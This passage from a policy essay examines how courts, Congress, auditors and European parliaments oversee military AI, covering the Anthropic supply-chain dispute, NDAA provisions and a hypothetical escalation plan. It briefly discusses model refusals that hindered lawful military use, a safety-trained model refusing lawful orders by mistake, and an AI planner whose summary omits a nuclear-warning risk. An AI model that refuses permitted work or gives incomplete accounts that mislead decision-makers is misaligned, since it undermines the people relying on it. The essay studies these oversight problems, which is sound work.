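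This evidence shows that a supplier's limits can hinder military use, but it is weak support for an emergency ban. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its model for government use after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also excused the department's failure to follow the procedure the law requires as a harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law also requires malicious intent.

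The two rulings interpret different statutes and so can coexist, but they disagree about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. The majority in Washington found no connection between the order and the company's public advocacy, and said the government issued it because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

For now, the department can keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case after the injunction.

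On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request. They pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he signed the formal determination, and called this a sign that the reasons came afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

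### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI agreed to let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, as did Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It announced the agreement within a day of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement also bars its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control.

This restriction is weaker than it sounds because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each attack. OpenAI has said that the agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so loosening the directive later shouldn't loosen the contract. That would be useful, but it would only preserve the limits the department had already chosen.

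NSPM-11 gave the department more power over all its suppliers. It told agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report them to two White House advisers.

A ban on remote shutdowns protects soldiers from losing a tool during a battle. But under such a ban, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault, as OpenAI did with its agents in 2026, may have to persuade the department before it can switch the model off.

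### A private veto or an empty limit

The department's principle is sound. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and the company could change its restrictions at any time without anyone's approval. If suppliers decided which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out, military policy would depend partly on which company had the best model that year. Elected officials should weigh Anthropic's warnings about Claude as evidence, since the company may know more about the model's faults than its customers do, but those warnings shouldn't settle the question.

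However, a restriction in a contract is a veto only if the customer has no alternative. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government could choose not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs. The department had other suppliers, so it could have ended the contract and bought from them. Its order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic was much harder to justify, because a contractor that uses Claude to process invoices gives Anthropic no control over a military operation.

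"Any lawful use" is also a weak limit where the law has gaps or is unclear. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons in general, and the main rule on them is a directive that the department can rewrite or waive. American agencies have for years bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI could combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people, and it isn't clear that existing law would always forbid this. Under such a contract, the department's own lawyers therefore decide the hardest cases.

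American law doesn't clearly settle whether a president may delegate the decision to start hostilities to a machine. Anthropic's two restrictions wouldn't have settled it either. Its terms, as both sides described them, barred Claude from spying on Americans and from firing weapons by itself, but allowed it to draft a campaign plan or advise a president to begin a war.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also discourage suppliers from building in other safeguards. If a model's training can count as a supply-chain risk because it might constrain operations, then so could training a model to refuse to help with a coup. Such a model would sometimes refuse lawful orders by mistake. The former officials warned that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a supply-chain risk designation.

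## What legislatures and courts can see, forbid and enforce

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive, and a supplier can change its terms of use, but neither can repeal a law. Congress can forbid a use of AI, refuse to pay for it, demand reports, question officials and send in auditors, and people the government has harmed can sue. Congress developed most of its powers to supervise ships, aircraft and troops, which are much easier to see than a program that drafts war plans.

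### A committee to prepare for general AI

Section 1535 of the NDAA for 2026 told the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair it, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services are among its members. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee has to:

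- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including general AI
- forecast which technologies could lead to general AI
- assess how adversaries might pursue and use it, and how to counter them
- analyse how such systems would affect commanders, including whether people could override them
- propose guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" and prevent misuse.

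The guardrails have to preserve human decisions only "to the extent practical". A committee that thought people were too slow for some operations could therefore lawfully recommend leaving the decisions in them to machines.

The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. The committee expires at the end of 2027. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. It must meet at least once every three months, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that it may meet only three or four times before the report is due.

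They found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed or had met. The department may still have met the deadline, because the law doesn't require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the committee within 60 days.

### Model assessments with a 500-user threshold

Section 1533 of the same act covers models already in use. It created a team that has until June 2027 to write a common framework for assessing them, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Congress set no minimum score. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models, a model could enter service and become obsolete before anyone assessed it.

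A system counts as "major" if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems used only for research or testing don't count. Maven, with 100,000 users, qualifies, but a system that advises a president and forty staff would not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The law tells the team to match the depth of an assessment to the risk of each use, but it doesn't define risk or clearly require an assessment of smaller systems.

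### The Senate committee's text, clause by clause

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more detailed rules in its draft NDAA for 2027.

The draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09. Putting this requirement in a statute would stop the department from dropping it on its own. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, though Basumallik and colleagues say it doesn't make clear whether the directive's waivers would survive.

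Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly had proposed a bill with that phrase in its title, and the committee used substantial parts of it. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 4682* (2026) summarises his definition as a human operator's ability to understand, supervise and intervene in a system. An officer who approved a recommendation every few seconds would probably not meet that definition, but if the final law omitted it, the law might require little more than a signature.

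According to Arms Control Today, systems must have a way for people to intervene or shut them down, fail-safes that allow manual control, and enough monitoring data for their supervisors. These rules suit a drone, which an operator can order home. They suit a planning system less well, because switching it off doesn't withdraw a plan that a general has already read, and manual control requires a headquarters that still employs people who can plan.

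The department would have to keep records of the "data and logic" behind target selection. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, investigators could use those records to see how old the imagery was. Recording a language model's logic would be harder, and a record of selected targets wouldn't show why a plan to negotiate never reached the president.

An incident repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because disasters alone are too rare to learn from. However, a terrible plan that a commander rejects will enter the repository only if somebody regards it as a fault and reports it.

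The draft bans the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike earlier presidential pledges, a statute would also bind the next president. The ban doesn't clearly cover AI used for warning or advice.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also forbid using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. Arms Control Today calls these protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

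The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and military AI. It would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Its table of contents, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), lists a section on using AI agents "at scale and speed". A legislature can want more of these systems and better supervision of them without contradicting itself. But the committee would rely on an office for testing whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds.

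Most of these clauses concern the use of force. They would apply more clearly to an autonomous drone than to a system that recommends starting a war, because a recommendation is not itself a use of force.

### The House bill and its rivals

The House bill gives the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and leaves more of the content to officials, but it requires procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. These procedures could complement the Senate's rules, since a record of what the software did is more useful if investigators also know whom to question. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), said lawmakers were responding to concern about civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain".

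A bill's definitions could matter as much as the duties it imposes. Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), covers a weapon system that can "select and engage" targets without further human intervention. The text of Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act published by the U.S. Congress covers one that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Under Schiff's wording, a system that only identified targets and left the shooting to people could count as an autonomous weapon. The HALO Act might therefore cover targeting software such as Maven, if lawyers accepted that the software was a weapon system.

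Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees the House and Senate bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Neither bill is law. On 14 July, the Senate failed to get the 60 votes it needed to take up its version, voting 50–46 in favor (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its version 216–212 on 22 July (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

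The Senate stalled over total spending and the war with Iran, not over AI, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Committee staff began negotiating a compromise in September. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still trying to add chip export restrictions to the final bill, so they had no agreed text and could not know which AI clauses would survive.

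If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The committee's AI rules largely follow a bill that Reed wrote with Senator Chris Coons, so a delay might not weaken them. The president could still veto the final bill, as Trump did with the NDAA for 2021, though Congress overrode him.

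### Refusing to pay

Congress can also limit a war by withholding money, as it did in 1973 to end the American bombing of Cambodia. In December 2026 Democrats were pressing for a similar limit on offensive operations against Iran, with an exception for self-defence, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

Congress could use a funding clause to bar spending on any system that orders the start of hostilities without the president's approval. The clause would be short and fairly clear, and Congress wouldn't need to know which systems existed. But it wouldn't stop a president from approving whatever the system recommended.

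Legislatures have less control over software than over a fleet when they use budgets, because a planning tool costs so little. The stopgap law that funds the Pentagon until 11 December generally bars new programmes, but adding a planning feature to a subscription that a headquarters already pays for may not count as a new programme.

Congress's oversight also depends on the type of funding. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drone production through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would instead move nearly $69 billion of the administration's wider request into annual funding, which gives Congress a chance every year to attach conditions or ask what the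 last year's money bought.

### Reports and hearings

Congress has gradually demanded more information about Directive 3000.09. Officials must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing it and send annual reports on autonomous weapons until 2029. Section 1061 of the NDAA for 2026 also requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver of the directive. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must explain why officials granted the waiver and how long they expect it to last.

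Under Section 1061, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board couldn't lawfully hide a waiver of the directive from the committees. But the directive doesn't cover campaign planning, so an AI planner would need no waiver and Section 1061 wouldn't require notice of it.

Requiring more reports doesn't necessarily improve oversight. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* cites a GAO count of more than 1,400 required defence reports in 2020, up from just over 500 in 2000. It also describes how Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon official, told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for one such report, then praised the result as its best in five years. This may be a sensible way to handle routine paperwork, but it would be a poor way to tell Congress about the faults of the AI that wrote the report.

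In a hearing, members can follow up on a vague answer. They could ask how often commanders have rejected the system's advice and who last tested it. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and a revived subcommittee for investigations.

Congress may find it harder to get information from companies. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that in November Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information and to work with the White House on those requests. Committees can still issue subpoenas, but the White House would learn early what they were looking for.

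### What the auditors found in October 2026

GAO's auditors can examine records and interview staff without waiting for a scandal. On 14 October 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of "responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making its AI safe and trustworthy.

The division in charge of this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

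GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that:

- six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations
- four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles
- three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

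Some projects were at an early stage, so a few of these gaps may close. Identifying a risk is also a good sign if the team then addresses it. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, which reported 378 uses of AI in February. The staffing figure is stronger evidence because it concerns the central office, whose three staff can't closely follow 378 uses of AI.

The principles are in a memo, which is weaker than a department instruction, and auditors can't order anyone to obey it. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with both of GAO's new recommendations, to give the Responsible AI Council a charter and to address the staff shortage. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out two older recommendations that remain open.

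### The double black box

Ashley Deeks calls the wider problem of overseeing such systems a "double black box". Secrecy hides national security programmes from the public and most legislators, and those programmes use AI models whose workings even their users don't fully understand. She argues that this makes it harder to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, and harder to get them to explain their decisions.

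Overseers can often work around either secrecy or an opaque model when they face only one of them. If people run a secret programme, a committee can question them behind closed doors, and they can explain what they did. If a model is opaque but public, thousands of researchers can test it and publish its faults. When a model is both opaque and secret, outsiders can't test it, and the officials who appear before the committee may not be able to explain it.

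Secrecy can also leave very few legislators able to ask questions. For the most sensitive defence programmes, the secretary can limit detailed reports to the chair and senior opposition member of each of four congressional committees and subcommittees, eight people in all. This group may not include an expert in machine learning, and its members can't describe the programme to an expert who lacks clearance.

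### Why courts usually defer

A person who wants to challenge a military AI system in an American court first has to show that it harmed them or is about to. That is difficult if the system's existence is secret.

Courts also treat many decisions about war as political questions that elected officials must answer. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the Clinton administration linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit dismissed their case, ruling that judges could not decide whether the president had been right to attack. If software had recommended the factory as a target, the court would probably have ruled the same way, since the president would still have made the decision.

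Even when a case goes ahead, the government can withhold evidence as a state secret. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1953, when widows of civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash asked for the accident report. The report, declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little that looked secret.

Some of this deference is justified because judges rarely have military expertise, they see only the evidence in one case, and voters can't remove federal judges who misjudge a threat. But courts defer on the assumption that someone in the executive branch has exercised judgement. If officials simply accepted a model's assessment, a court that defers to them is in practice deferring to the model.

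Courts can check the government more easily when statutes are clear. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. Anthropic could challenge its exclusion from defence contracts because it had lost business and could point to statutes that limited the defence department. If Congress banned a specific use of AI, judges could decide whether officials had broken the ban without deciding whether a war was wise.

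### One escalation plan and ten checks

Suppose a rival's navy seizes two merchant ships. A classified planning system with 60 users drafts three responses and recommends destroying the rival's coastal radars. Two of the radars also warn of nuclear attack, so destroying them might make the rival think a nuclear strike has begun. The system's summary doesn't mention their warning role. The president approves the plan, and the strikes start six hours after the seizure.

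| Check | When it applies | What it would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional funding | Before the crisis | Perhaps a budget line for planning software |
| Section 1533 assessment | Before the crisis | Probably nothing, with only 60 users |
| Directive 3000.09 review | Before the crisis | Nothing, because a planner isn't a weapon |
| Steering committee's report | Before the crisis | General dangers of advanced AI, not this fault |
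| Military staff and president | During the six hours | The missing warning, if someone knows the radars |
| War Powers report | Within 48 hours of the first strike | The start of hostilities, but not who or what drafted the plan |
| Closed hearing | Probably weeks later | The omission, if members ask for the original draft |
| Incident repository, if enacted | Afterwards | The omission, if someone reports it |
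| GAO audit | Perhaps a year later | The omission, if auditors choose this system |
| Court case | Years later, if at all | Probably nothing, because judges would dismiss it |

Only the president and the staff could catch this fault before the strikes. The checks before the crisis don't cover the plan, and those that might reveal the omission come after the rival has had to decide whether it is under nuclear attack. Even if the planner were on the list of 378 uses, a GAO audit of ten chosen at random would have less than a 3% chance of including it.

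Congress could reduce the risk beforehand by requiring testing for every system that drafts war plans, however few people use it, and by requiring a named officer to check each plan for effects on a rival's nuclear forces. That officer would need a source of information other than the system's own summary.

### When secrecy and speed are necessary

Defenders of executive control reply, with good reason, that some decisions require secrecy and speed. A rival that learned which model drafts American plans could study how it behaves and prepare for its advice. The raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 would have failed if news of it had leaked. Congress can't hold a useful debate in six hours while the sailors on the seized ships are in danger.

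These are good reasons to keep a plan secret and let a president act quickly, but much weaker reasons to keep Congress from knowing that a planning system exists or how well it did in tests. Officials can give Congress that information months before a crisis, so it doesn't delay the response when the ships are seized.

American law on covert action already combines secrecy with a written record. The president must sign a finding that the operation is necessary and report it to the intelligence committees, or in extraordinary circumstances to only eight congressional leaders. Congress could require a similar finding and report before the armed forces use AI to draft plans for starting or escalating a war. The report would identify the system, its test results and the official responsible for it.

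Legislators who learned of a serious fault still couldn't tell voters about it, and every extra person who knows a secret adds some risk of a leak. But the legislators could question the official in private or refuse to fund the system.

### Parliaments in Britain and the European Union

British parliamentary committees can take evidence and publish recommendations, but they can't make ministers follow them. In practice, the Commons Defence Committee sees secret documents only when the government agrees. After spending much of 2023 studying AI in weapons, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon and to lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command. Ministers defended human control of nuclear weapons but declined to adopt a definition, saying that a narrow one could quickly become dated. The inquiry usefully made the government explain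 itself in public, but ministers remained free to leave the term undefined.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and an army, the Act can cover the civilian product but not the army's use of the model. Civilian testing might still expose faults that matter to the army.

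The EU has put one limit on military AI through its budget. The European Defence Fund can't pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of targets. This rule doesn't stop a member state from paying for such a weapon itself, and it doesn't cover AI that plans military campaigns.

National parliaments can have more say over the decision to fight. Germany's Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad, normally before they begin, though the government can act first in an emergency. That rule would still apply if an AI drafted the campaign.
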